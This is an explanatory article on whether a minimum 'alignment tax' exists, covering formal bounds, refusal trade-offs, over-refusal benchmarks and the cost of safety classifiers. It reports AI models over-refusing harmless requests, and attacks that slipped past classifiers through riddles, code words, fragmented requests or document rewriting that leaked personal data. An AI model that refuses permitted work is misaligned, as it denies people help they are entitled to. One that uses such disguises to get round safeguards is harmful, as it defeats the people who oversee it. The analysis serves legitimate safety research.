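# Is there a minimum alignment tax? Lower bounds on the capability lost when AI systems are made safer

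## What the alignment tax is and what a lower bound on it would say

The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is the capability that an AI system loses when its developers make it safer. A language model trained to refuse requests for help with weapons may also refuse to help a chemistry student, or score a few points lower on a translation test after the safety training. Researchers have measured such losses in many models. These measurements don't show that the losses are unavoidable, because one training method may lower a model's score by five points when a better one would not lower it at all. A minimum alignment tax would be a loss that no available method could avoid, and showing that one exists takes a mathematical argument that covers all of those methods.

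During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Most safety training is fine-tuning, and it changes the same numerical parameters that hold what the model learned in pretraining, so teaching a model to refuse requests can also make it worse at arithmetic or translation.

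The best-known form of safety training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write example answers, and developers fine-tune a language model to imitate them. People then compare the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

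That last step can push a model towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from where it started. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, and π(y) is the probability after training, then

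KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a model refused a certain prompt half the time before training and nine times in ten afterwards. Counting only "refuse" and "answer" as outcomes, the divergence is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), about 0.37 with natural logarithms. This number measures movement and says nothing about damage: the same shift is an improvement if the prompt asks for nerve gas and a loss if it asks for a soup recipe.

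### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax predates the measurements of it. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that building an aligned system, one that does what its makers intend, takes extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot do everything the fastest way. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as able as people across most kinds of task.) He compared a careful project with one that cuts every corner, assuming both had the same ideas and similar computing power, and expected the careful one to take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less.

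The loss in that argument is time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who credited the idea of a tax to Yudkowsky, applied it to competence instead in a talk in August 2019. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists that talk as the earliest known use of the term. Christiano described a tension between an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" and one that is "competent or intelligent", and the tax was the gap between them. When Christiano (2019) posted the talk as *AI alignment landscape*, a reader, Rohin Shah, defined the tax more broadly as the extra technical cost of safety, so the term covered both lost ability and added work almost from the start.

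By 2021, researchers were also using the term for something they measured. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) reported that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes".

Jan Leike distinguished three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post written while he was at OpenAI. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by applying RLHF to GPT-3, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. The delay was about nine months, though he thought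 that with code and data already in place OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three.

The question of a minimum tax here concerns only the performance tax. Labour and delay matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to bother with alignment, but they burden the developer and don't necessarily reduce the model's capability.

### The minimum tax as a function of the safety gain

Take a class M of methods, for instance all the ways of fine-tuning one particular model, and a fixed budget R of computing power, data and whatever else the methods consume. Each method m within the budget produces a model with some safety gain G(m) over the starting model and some capability loss L(m) relative to a baseline. The minimum tax for a safety gain of at least s is

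T(s) = inf { L(m) : m in M, cost(m) ≤ R, G(m) ≥ s }.

The infimum, inf, is the largest number that none of these losses falls below. It differs from a minimum only when methods can get arbitrarily close to some loss without reaching it. If no method in the class achieves the gain s, T(s) is infinite by convention.

T never falls as s rises. Every method that gains at least 20 points of safety also gains at least 10, so raising the requirement can only remove methods from the choice, and the smallest loss among those left cannot be lower than before. Adding new methods to the class can lower T or leave it unchanged. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes how this works in practice. Better safety techniques push out the trade-off frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither safety nor usefulness can rise without the other falling, so the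 same loss of usefulness gains more safety. With a bigger safety budget, the developer gives up more usefulness using the techniques it already has.

An experiment tests one method, so it gives an upper bound on the tax. If a fine-tuning run gains 20 points of safety and loses 4 of capability, then, measurement error aside, T(20) is at most 4 for every class that contains that run. A lower bound of 4 is a much stronger claim. It means that every method in the class that gains 20 points, including those nobody has tried, loses at least 4. Since each experiment gives only an upper bound, a thousand experiments with losses of 4 or more would not prove this, though they would be some evidence that methods with smaller losses are hard to find.

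T(s) also holds the starting model fixed, so a bound for one model may not hold for a stronger one. *Safety tax functions* (2024) instead treats the tax as a function of the system's capability.

### An example with three methods

Suppose a starting model scores 80 on a capability test, and three invented methods give the following results, measured against that model.

| Method | Safety gain | Capability loss |
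|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 4 |
| C | 15 | 6 |

On a plot with safety gain on the horizontal axis and capability loss on the vertical axis, A lies low on the left, B lies further right and higher, and C lies between them horizontally and above both. C is worse than B because it gains less safety and loses more capability. If the class contains only these three methods, T(10) is 1. T(15) and T(20) are both 4, because B meets both requirements and A meets neither. T(25) is infinite because no method gains 25 points. The curve is a staircase that steps up where A, and then B, can no longer meet the requirement, and C lies above it.

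Now suppose someone invents D, which gains 20 points and loses 2. T(15) and T(20) fall from 4 to 2, while T(10) stays at 1. The earlier value of T(20) was exact for the class of three methods but only an upper bound for the class of all fine-tuning methods, and no one could have told from the results for A, B and C how loose that bound was.

T can fall even without a new training method. A developer who has only A and B could toss a coin for each incoming question to choose which of the two resulting models answers it. If both scores are averages over questions, the mixture gains 15 points and loses 2.5, less than the 4 that B loses. So T(15) is 4 or 2.5 depending on whether the class admits coin tosses. A proof has to settle this detail, which an informal claim about "the" trade-off leaves open.

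*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) contains a plot of this kind. The experiment trained Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, to give less weight to the value of power, and recorded six checkpoints along each training run. One run used supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers. The other used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The tax in this plot measures side effects across the model's system of values rather than lost performance, but the geometry is the same. The two methods passed through different regions of the plot. Dashed lines mark the frontier of the plotted checkpoints, but the experiment could not show where the frontier of all methods lies.

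### What a bound has to fix

A claim such as "this much safety lowers capability by at least three points" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the safety measure, the capability measure, the class of methods, the resources, the baseline, and whether the scores are averages or worst cases.

Whether there is a minimum alignment tax can depend on how safety and capability are measured. A model that refuses every request has a perfect safety record if only harmful requests are counted. The tax then looks very small if the capability measure ignores refusals, and very large if it counts them against the model. Redwood Research lists several definitions of safety and usefulness that its staff have used in different contexts. One defines safety as the probability that the developer's AI doesn't cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Another defines usefulness as the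 speed of the developer's progress relative to its speed if it ignored that risk. A bound relating one pair of measures implies nothing about another pair without further argument.

Capability is also awkward because, as *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) explains, it has many parts, and a constraint can reduce one of them while making the system more valuable. A pretrained model can produce a far wider range of text than the same model after RLHF, but most of that range is useless to a paying customer, so the narrower model is worth more. RLHF therefore imposes a large tax if capability means breadth of output and a negative one if it means help with office work, and both measures are valid.

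Leike suggests measuring the tax in extra computation instead of lost points. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at the time of use to recover its original score, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. (His second example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, has a tax of 30% by this definition, not the 40% he gives, because nine tenths of the tasks need one unit of computation each and one tenth need four, an average of 1.3.) The budget R belongs in the definition because the same pair of models may show no loss in score when extra computation is allowed but a clear loss when computation is held fixed.

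A lower bound is easier to prove for a narrow class of methods, but it is also less interesting. For example, fine-tuning methods that keep the KL divergence from the starting model below some limit are only a small part of all the ways to build a model from the same data and computing power. Even if every such method provably loses capability, a developer might avoid the loss by training the model differently from the beginning.

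*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) considers fine-tuning that is meant to preserve a model's existing safe behaviour. It defines degradation on each safety prompt as the rise in the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the safe answer) compared with the starting model. The usual constraint limits the average degradation, but the paper proves that a model can satisfy such a constraint and still regress on a sizeable fraction of the prompts. For example, if the loss falls by 0.1 on 90 prompts out of 100 and rises by 0.9 on the other 10, the average change is zero. The minimum tax for average safety may therefore be much lower than the minimum tax for safety on every prompt, because any method that preserves safety on every prompt also preserves it on average, while many methods preserve it only on average.

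### Two baselines

Leike defines the performance tax relative to the pretrained model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does the same, defining the tax as the pretrained model's score on a general test suite minus its score after safety training. This baseline is convenient because developers have the pretrained model and can test it. The alternative baseline is the most capable model that the same resources could have produced with no safety requirement. Leike uses something close to this when he discusses DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose safeguards made some legitimate uses harder. He counts this as a tax because the system did worse on those uses than it could have done without the safeguards.

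Call the starting model's score C₀ and the best obtainable score C*. The tax can be negative when measured against C₀ but not against C*, because by definition no safe model can score above C*. Suppose the starting model scores 80, fine-tuning it purely for capability would raise its score to 88, and the same amount of fine-tuning with a safety requirement raises it to 84. The tax on the safe model is then −4 measured against the starting model and +4 measured against the best obtainable one.

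The two versions of the minimum tax differ by a constant:

T(s) against C₀ = T(s) against C* − (C* − C₀).

Changing the baseline shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. The additional capability lost in moving from 10 points of safety to 20, T(20) − T(10), is the same with either baseline, so part of the disagreement over negative taxes is about where to put the zero. Nobody observes the baseline C*. Finding it would require spending the whole budget again, in the best possible way, on a model with no safety requirement, and an experimenter who tries this can only estimate C* from below.

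### Are negative taxes possible, or positive ones inevitable?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) disputes the expectation that making AI systems safer must reduce their capability. Its main example is RLHF, which made GPT-4 both more useful and better aligned than the base model OpenAI built it from. The leading laboratories adopted RLHF because they needed it for a competitive product, whatever they thought about long-term risk. The post argues that some techniques shift the whole trade-off curve, although a developer using one may still have to choose between a little more performance and a little more alignment.

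One reader replied that zero was the right minimum after all. He argued that if the people giving feedback had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness, the model's capabilities would hardly have suffered and would probably have improved. This argument changes the baseline from C₀ to C*. Comparing GPT-4 with its base model shows a negative tax against C₀, but GPT-4 has had a great deal of extra training. The comparison doesn't measure T(s) against C*, which would require a GPT-4 trained with the same amount of feedback, all of it about helpfulness.

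The post's defenders answered that RLHF inherently improves both qualities, so one cannot remove the alignment and keep the rest. Even if that is right, the tax measured against C* cannot fall below zero. It is zero when some model that meets the safety requirement is as capable as any the budget allows, which would still be excellent news. But another commenter pointed out that alignment work may make AI more useful on average while a safe version of some future, very powerful system remains harder to build than a dangerous one.

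Steven Byrnes had taken the opposite view in October 2021, in a post listed as further reading on the LessWrong forum's *Alignment Tax* page. He argued that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable for practical reasons. Testing a system before release uses staff, time and computing power that could have gone into a more capable successor. Keeping people in the loop slows the system down. Withholding money or open access to the internet limits what it can accomplish. He granted that some testing helps capability, because developers learn what is going wrong, but argued that beyond a certain amount it helps only safety.

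With a fixed budget, the argument shows that the tax against C* is positive if the only plan that maximises capability includes less testing than the safety requirement demands. But several of his examples are development taxes or restrictions on deployment, and supervising a model closely does not make it worse at mathematics. The argument also does not establish how large the tax is. It shows that many methods have a setting that trades capability for safety, but how much capability is lost depends on the method, and another method may lose much less.

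Raphaël Millière's *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) offers a more specific reason to expect a tax. Language models remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks, prompts that reliably elicit unsafe behaviour. Millière traced this vulnerability to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from the user's instructions alone, which also makes the models useful. He concluded that alignment is intrinsically difficult to achieve without severely undermining their capabilities. In effect, he conjectured that T(s) is large when s includes resistance to hostile prompts. Unlike most such arguments, his identifies a mechanism, but it does not rule out a method for telling which instructions a model should learn from and which it should ignore.

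Some definitions of the safety tax assume that it is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the loss that occurs because fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, and cites studies in which particular methods lost something. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, reads comparable evidence more cautiously. It finds that the studies measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming an unavoidable loss. That reading is sounder, because the loss under a particular method gives only an upper bound on T(s).

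In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar and colleagues (2024) wrote that researchers had poorly characterised the trade-offs between safety and performance. They asked for a better formalisation, and for work on whether the trade-offs are fundamental or would disappear with better methods. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (March 2026) still described the alignment literature as lacking formal impossibility results for the coupling of safety and utility, although its list of related work includes one proved trade-off in a narrower setting, between a classifier's accuracy and its robustness to manipulated inputs.

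## Refusing harmful requests that look like harmless ones

Some of the capability lost in fine-tuning comes from imperfect training methods. To exclude that part, we can consider a policy that can give any answer to any request. If even this policy becomes less useful when it is made safer, the loss comes from the requests themselves, and a better training method cannot remove it.

### The best policy, one request at a time

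Let u(x, a) be the usefulness of answer a to request x, and h(x, a) its harm. A policy π picks an answer to each request, possibly at random, and U(π) and H(π) are its average usefulness and harm over all traffic. Suppose the developer would give up λ units of usefulness to prevent one unit of harm. The best policy then maximises

U(π) − λH(π).

Both averages are sums over requests, and the answer to one request does not constrain the answer to another. The developer can therefore maximise the total by choosing, for each request, the answer with the largest u(x, a) − λh(x, a).

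Call the resulting policy π_λ. No other policy π scores higher on this objective, and rearranging that inequality gives

U(π_λ) − U(π) ≥ λ · (H(π_λ) − H(π)).

So a policy that does one unit less harm than π_λ is at least λ units less useful. If the safety gain s is the fall in average harm, λ is the marginal tax, the slope of T(s) at that point. (Where the curve has a corner, a whole range of λ gives the same policy.)

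Suppose a question about household chemicals has three possible answers. A full answer has usefulness 10 and harm 4, a partial answer has usefulness 7 and harm 1, and a refusal scores 0 on both. The full answer is best when λ is below 1, the partial answer is best between 1 and 7, and refusal is best above 7. Moving from the full answer to the partial one loses one unit of usefulness for each unit of harm removed, while moving from the partial answer to a refusal loses seven units of usefulness to remove the last unit of harm.

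If every request has an answer that is both harmless and as useful as any other, the developer can choose that answer, and T(s) is zero for every achievable s. This condition is plausible if, for example, the usefulness measure ignores whatever a poisoner gains from good advice on poisons. Refusing a known poisoner then loses no usefulness, and a developer who knew every user's intent could refuse all the harmful requests and answer all the others with no alignment tax.

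### A floor when intent is hidden

Developers don't know every user's intent. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of needless refusals, quotes an example from OpenAI's guidelines in which the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, a message that a shoplifter could also send.

Let x be everything the system can see, including the request, the earlier conversation and any account details. Let P(x) be the probability of x when the request is harmless, and Q(x) the probability of x when it is harmful. A refusal rule r(x) gives the probability that the system refuses when it sees x. Its rate of false refusals is α = Σ P(x)r(x), and its rate of harmful compliance is β = 1 − Σ Q(x)r(x).

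The total variation distance TV(P,Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of requests. The set that achieves it contains every x for which Q(x) is greater than P(x). Adding the two error rates gives

α + β = 1 − Σ r(x) · (Q(x) − P(x)) ≥ 1 − TV(P,Q).

The inequality holds because r(x) lies between 0 and 1. The sum is largest when the rule always refuses where Q exceeds P and never refuses elsewhere, and it then equals TV(P,Q).

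This bound applies to every refusal rule that depends only on x, including randomized rules, regardless of the resources needed to train or run them. It depends on the overlap between the requests of two groups of people, which is different from the overlap between safety data and task data in fine-tuning.

If TV(P,Q) is 0.9, the two error rates must add up to at least 10%, so a developer who cuts compliance with harmful requests to 1% must accept a false refusal rate of at least 9%.

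To turn this into a loss over all traffic, suppose that 99% of requests are harmless, that answering a harmless request is worth one unit, and that nothing else has value. Of 10,000 requests, 9,900 are harmless and 100 harmful. A rule that answers only one of the harmful requests must refuse at least 891 of the harmless ones. Compared with a model that answers everything, it gives up 0.0891 units per request, or about nine harmless answers for each harmful one it stops. More generally, if w is the share of harmless requests and s is the fall in harmful compliance from 100%, then

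T(s) ≥ w · max(0, s − TV(P,Q)).

With a TV of 0.9, this formula gives a positive lower bound on the capability lost only beyond the first 90 points of safety.

### The exact frontier

The lower bound on the sum of the errors may not be achievable at the level of harmful compliance that a developer wants. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, gives the exact trade-off. The best rule refuses when the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) is above some threshold t, answers when it is below t, and may choose at random when it equals t.

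For the proof, let r* be this rule and r any other. For every request, (r*(x) − r(x)) · (Q(x) − tP(x)) is at least zero, because r* refuses wherever the second factor is positive and answers wherever it is negative. Summing over requests shows that the extra share of harmful requests r* catches is at least t times its extra false refusals. So if r makes no more false refusals than r*, it cannot catch more harmful requests.

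Here is an invented case with four kinds of request and a TV of 0.9.

| Kind of request | Share of harmless requests | Share of harmful requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless | 82% | 0% | 0 |
| Slightly suspicious | 12% | 4% | 1/3 |
| Very suspicious | 6% | 18% | 3 |
| Openly harmful | 0% | 78% | infinite |

Refusing only the openly harmful requests causes no false refusals but leaves harmful compliance at 22%. Refusing the very suspicious ones too gives 6% false refusals and 4% harmful compliance, which add up to the minimum possible total of 10%. Cutting harmful compliance to 1% requires also refusing three quarters of the slightly suspicious requests, which raises false refusals to 15%. The simple bound only shows that they must be at least 9%. With the same overlap, they would be exactly 9% if harmless and harmful users sent the ambiguous requests equally often,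 so the size of the overlap alone doesn't determine the tax.

The same λ as before sets the threshold. If each harmful answer counts as one unit of harm and 99% of traffic is still harmless, refusing the very suspicious requests turns away 33 harmless users for each harmful one, so it makes sense only if λ is at least 33. For the slightly suspicious requests, λ must be at least 297.

### What moves the floor

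P and Q describe what the system can see, so giving it more information can lower the floor but never raise it, because a rule can ignore the extra information. In the simplest case with a TV of 0.9, a tenth of harmless requests and a tenth of harmful ones come from the same pool of ambiguous wordings, with each wording equally common in both groups, and the rest never overlap. Suppose the developer can now verify identities, and that among users who send ambiguous requests, 80% of the harmless ones hold a professional credential and 5% of the harmful ones hold a stolen or fraudulent one. If the model answers ambiguous requests only from credential holders, it falsely refuses 2% of harmless requests and complies with 0.5% of harmful ones. Without the check, keeping harmful compliance at 0.5% would require refusing 9.5% of harmless requests. The check raises TV to 0.975, but the remaining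 false refusals all fall on harmless users without a credential.

More context can also help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's safety classifiers are separate models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early version evaluated the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past it by asking for answers in riddles or code words, which look harmless without the prompt. The replacement evaluates the answer together with the prompt. In tests with paid attackers, the rate of serious breaches fell from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000. These counts are small, but the change is in the expected direction.

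Attackers can lower TV by changing Q, because a harmful user can copy the wording of harmless users. If the copy were perfect, TV would be zero and no refusal rule could do better than a coin toss. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) gives an example from tests of whether models leak personal data. GPT-5 leaked nothing when the request looked like a database query. But language models are routinely asked to rewrite documents, and when GPT-5 was asked to rewrite a confidential record in its own words, it leaked the data 93.4% of the time.

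Disguising a harmful request can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split a request into fragments and disguised the output. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without an attack, and 32.3% and 49% under the two attacks. An attacker who hides a request well may therefore get worse help, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that people can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

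The floor also assumes that the model can only answer or refuse. In the earlier case with a shared pool of ambiguous wordings, suppose that a partial answer gives a harmless user 60% of the value of a full one and allows a harmful user to do 10% of the harm. Giving a partial answer to every ambiguous request cuts harm to 1% of what it would be if the model answered everything. Harmless users lose 4% of the value, compared with 9% under the best rule that only answers or refuses. How much partial answers help in practice depends on whether the useful part can be separated from the dangerous part, and for some requests it probably can't.

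### Over-refusal in tests

Cui and colleagues built the first large benchmark of false refusals (over-refusal). They used Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, to write harmful prompts and rewrite them as safe prompts that still looked risky. They then used a vote among three other models to check whether each result was safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

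That rank correlation measures whether the models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more safe ones, not how many safe ones they refuse. Models that differed only in their threshold for refusing would show a perfect correlation whether the minimum refusal rate on safe prompts was 50% or 0.1%. The hard subset contains only prompts that several large models had already refused, so refusal rates on it are much higher than on ordinary traffic.

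In the same experiments, the trade-off between safety and false refusals depended heavily on the model. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be helpful and safe, GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on safe ones. Mistral-large's rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and only 10 on safe ones. At most one of these trade-offs could be near the minimum.

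Training can also reduce false refusals without an obvious loss of safety. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 safe but alarming prompts that human annotators had checked. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than half of them. They then fine-tuned several small pretrained models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 of their own, whose answers distinguish safe from unsafe readings of the question. Llama-3 8B trained on both sets gave useful responses to 98.8% of the safe prompts, compared with 57.4% when trained on the general examples alone. Its safety on four sets of harmful prompts stayed level or rose slightly, and its scores on general knowledge and school mathematics also rose slightly.

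The gain was smaller on Cui and colleagues' hard prompts, from 44.6% to 64.7%, so part of the improvement may come from training and testing on prompts from the same generator. The scoring is also generous, because a safe partial answer counts as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave one to every request would score 100% on both, and one of the fine-tuned models comes close to that. The result is encouraging for partial answers if they help harmless users and withhold what harmful users need, but it doesn't show that the model can distinguish the two groups.

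Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to make a model think harder about ambiguous prompts. Their model, SEAR-1.5B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On harmful prompts, training rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful ideas and separately rewarded the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, it rewarded helpfulness. They scored the model by taking the quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the squares) of its rate of resisting two automated attacks and its rate of complying with three sets of alarming but harmless prompts. SEAR scored 0.930, while the same starting model scored 0.892 when trained with a reward for the answer alone.

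The quadratic mean implies that the two error rates together fell from about 22% to about 14%. More reasoning about the same prompt gives the system no new information about the user, so the improvement moved the model closer to the frontier without moving the frontier itself. At least eight percentage points of the earlier combined error were therefore avoidable on these tests.

Testing models on paraphrased prompts suggests that more refusals are avoidable. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from existing benchmarks and found that models often accept one wording and reject a close equivalent. The ideal rule would do this only if harmful users favoured the rejected wording, and those users can simply rephrase after a refusal. Some of the pairs may differ in meaning, though, because the similarity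 filter was fairly loose.

### Do these tests estimate total variation distance?

Any refusal test gives a lower bound on TV for its own prompts. Since α + β is at least 1 − TV, TV is at least 1 − α − β, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Deniz and colleagues generated new harmful and harmless prompts, kept those that best separated strong models from weak ones, and published both refusal rates.

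| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts (%) | Compliance with harmless prompts (%) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 93.8 | 96.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude-4.5 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-120B | 99.4 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Claude-3.5 | 99.3 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5 | 100.0 | 55.5 |

The best result suggests that TV on these prompts is at least about 0.90, which would make the floor at most 10%. This estimate is approximate, because a safe response to a harmful prompt need not be a refusal, and a small model may look safe partly because its answers are poor. The table also shows a clearly avoidable loss. Claude-3.5 refused 32.2% of the harmless prompts, while GPT-120B refused only 12.7% and was slightly safer.

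A lower bound on TV estimated from a model's behaviour can be far too low. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 23 languages and tested three models. In widely used languages such as English and Chinese, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts. In six languages with little text online, including Yoruba and Khmer, they refused 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.8% of harmless ones. The difference of 34 points suggests a TV of at least 0.34. But accurate translation doesn't make harmful requests more similar to harmless ones, so the true TV should hardly change between languages. The models' internal activations still separated most of the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, along a direction that also affects refusal. Using those activations to control refusals raised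 the average difference to 54.5 points.

None of these studies estimates TV for real users. In the benchmarks, models or annotators mostly label prompts harmful or harmless based on their text. If the label depends only on the text, P and Q cannot overlap, so TV is exactly 1 and the floor is zero. Every false refusal in such a test is then a mistake that a better rule could avoid. To measure the floor, researchers would need to know who sent each request and why, and then count how often people with different intentions sent the same one. For example, the shoplifting question can be labeled safe in the benchmark, but the label doesn't show what share of the people who ask it are shoplifters.

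### What safety classifiers cost on live traffic

*Exstill* (2026) reports that the first published version of Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety measures, from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems. They measured computation on a scale where their own version of the older design was 100. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

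| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack queries | Production queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050 |

The final system saves computation with a linear probe, a simple calculation on activations that the main model has already produced. The probe watches every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which helps make the final decision. *Exstill* puts the overhead of the new generation at roughly 1% of computation, so most of the original 23.7% was specific to one design. However, OpenAI monitors all tool use by its GPT-6 Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment and, according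 to *Exstill*, describes the computation required as significant.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifiers ran in the background. Even if every flagged query was harmless, that is five refusals per 10,000 requests, compared with 891 in the example with a TV of 0.9. The comparison is favorable to the classifiers because they cover a narrow subject. Most people who ask Claude for help with an essay or a spreadsheet write nothing that resembles a question about nerve agents, so harmless requests are easy to separate from harmful ones on average. The live traffic also does not show how many harmful requests the system missed, so one of the two terms in α + β is unknown.

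The average refusal rate also doesn't show whose requests are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If toxicologists and virologists sent one request in a thousand, a system could refuse half of their requests and still have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%.

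## Avoiding invalid or unsafe outputs at the cost of coverage

The lower bound on refusal errors came from uncertainty about users. A model can also be uncertain about which of its own outputs are acceptable. A cautious model may produce only the few it is certain are acceptable and never use the other acceptable ones. Since 2024, a branch of learning theory has studied how much of the acceptable set such a model must give up, with results that apply to every possible algorithm.

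*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes the problem as a game. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. The generator has a countable list of candidate languages (they can be numbered first, second, third and so on) and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, and reveals its strings one per step, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each step, the generator outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it is never told whether that string belongs to K. The generator succeeds if, from some finite step onwards, all its outputs belong to K.

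They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list. Mark Gold had proved in 1967 that no algorithm can, in general, eventually identify K. Generating from K is easier because it doesn't require identifying K.

### A game with three languages

Suppose the candidates are all positive whole numbers, the even numbers, and the multiples of ten.

| Step | Adversary reveals | Candidates still possible | Generator outputs |
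|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | all three | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | all three | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | whole numbers, even numbers | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | whole numbers | 1 |

The generator always uses the smallest candidate that fits the examples, so its outputs belong to K whichever candidate K is. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a simpler strategy that can fail, which is to use the first candidate on the list until an example contradicts it. If K is the even numbers, this strategy can produce odd numbers forever, because no example ever contradicts "all whole numbers".

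Avoiding invalid outputs can reduce coverage in this game. The generator kept to multiples of ten for two steps even though K was all the whole numbers. With three nested candidates this restriction is temporary, because the adversary must eventually reveal a number like 7. With infinitely many candidates it can last forever. Let L_n contain the numbers from 1 to n and all the powers of two, and let the list of candidates consist of every L_n together with the set of all positive whole numbers. Suppose K is that last set and the adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on. After m steps L_m is still possible, and its only unseen members are powers of two. A generator that always uses the smallest candidate consistent with the revealed numbers therefore outputs only powers of two. It never makes a mistake, but it covers only about 20 of the first million numbers.

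Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has this weakness on some lists. They compared it to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small part of the range of outputs it should produce, and asked whether a valid generator could avoid it.

### Half of the language is always within reach

To measure breadth, put the strings of K in a fixed order k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and let O be the set of everything the generator ever outputs. The lower density of O in K is

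d(O, K) = lim inf |O ∩ {k₁, …, k_N}| / N as N grows,

which is the share of the first N strings that the generator covers in the long run, taking the low points if the share keeps fluctuating.

No generator can guarantee coverage of more than one half, even if it knows K from the start. At each step the adversary reveals the earliest string that neither player has produced, and the generator can no longer output that string. The adversary reveals about half of the first N strings this way before the generator can output them. The limit is one half because the players alternate, producing one string each, so a generator with C outputs per step could reach C/(C+1).

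Kleinberg and Fan Wei first found an algorithm that guarantees one eighth on every countable list. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) then raised the guarantee to one half, which is the best possible. If the adversary reveals only part of K, with density α, the best possible guarantee is α/2, and the paper achieves it.

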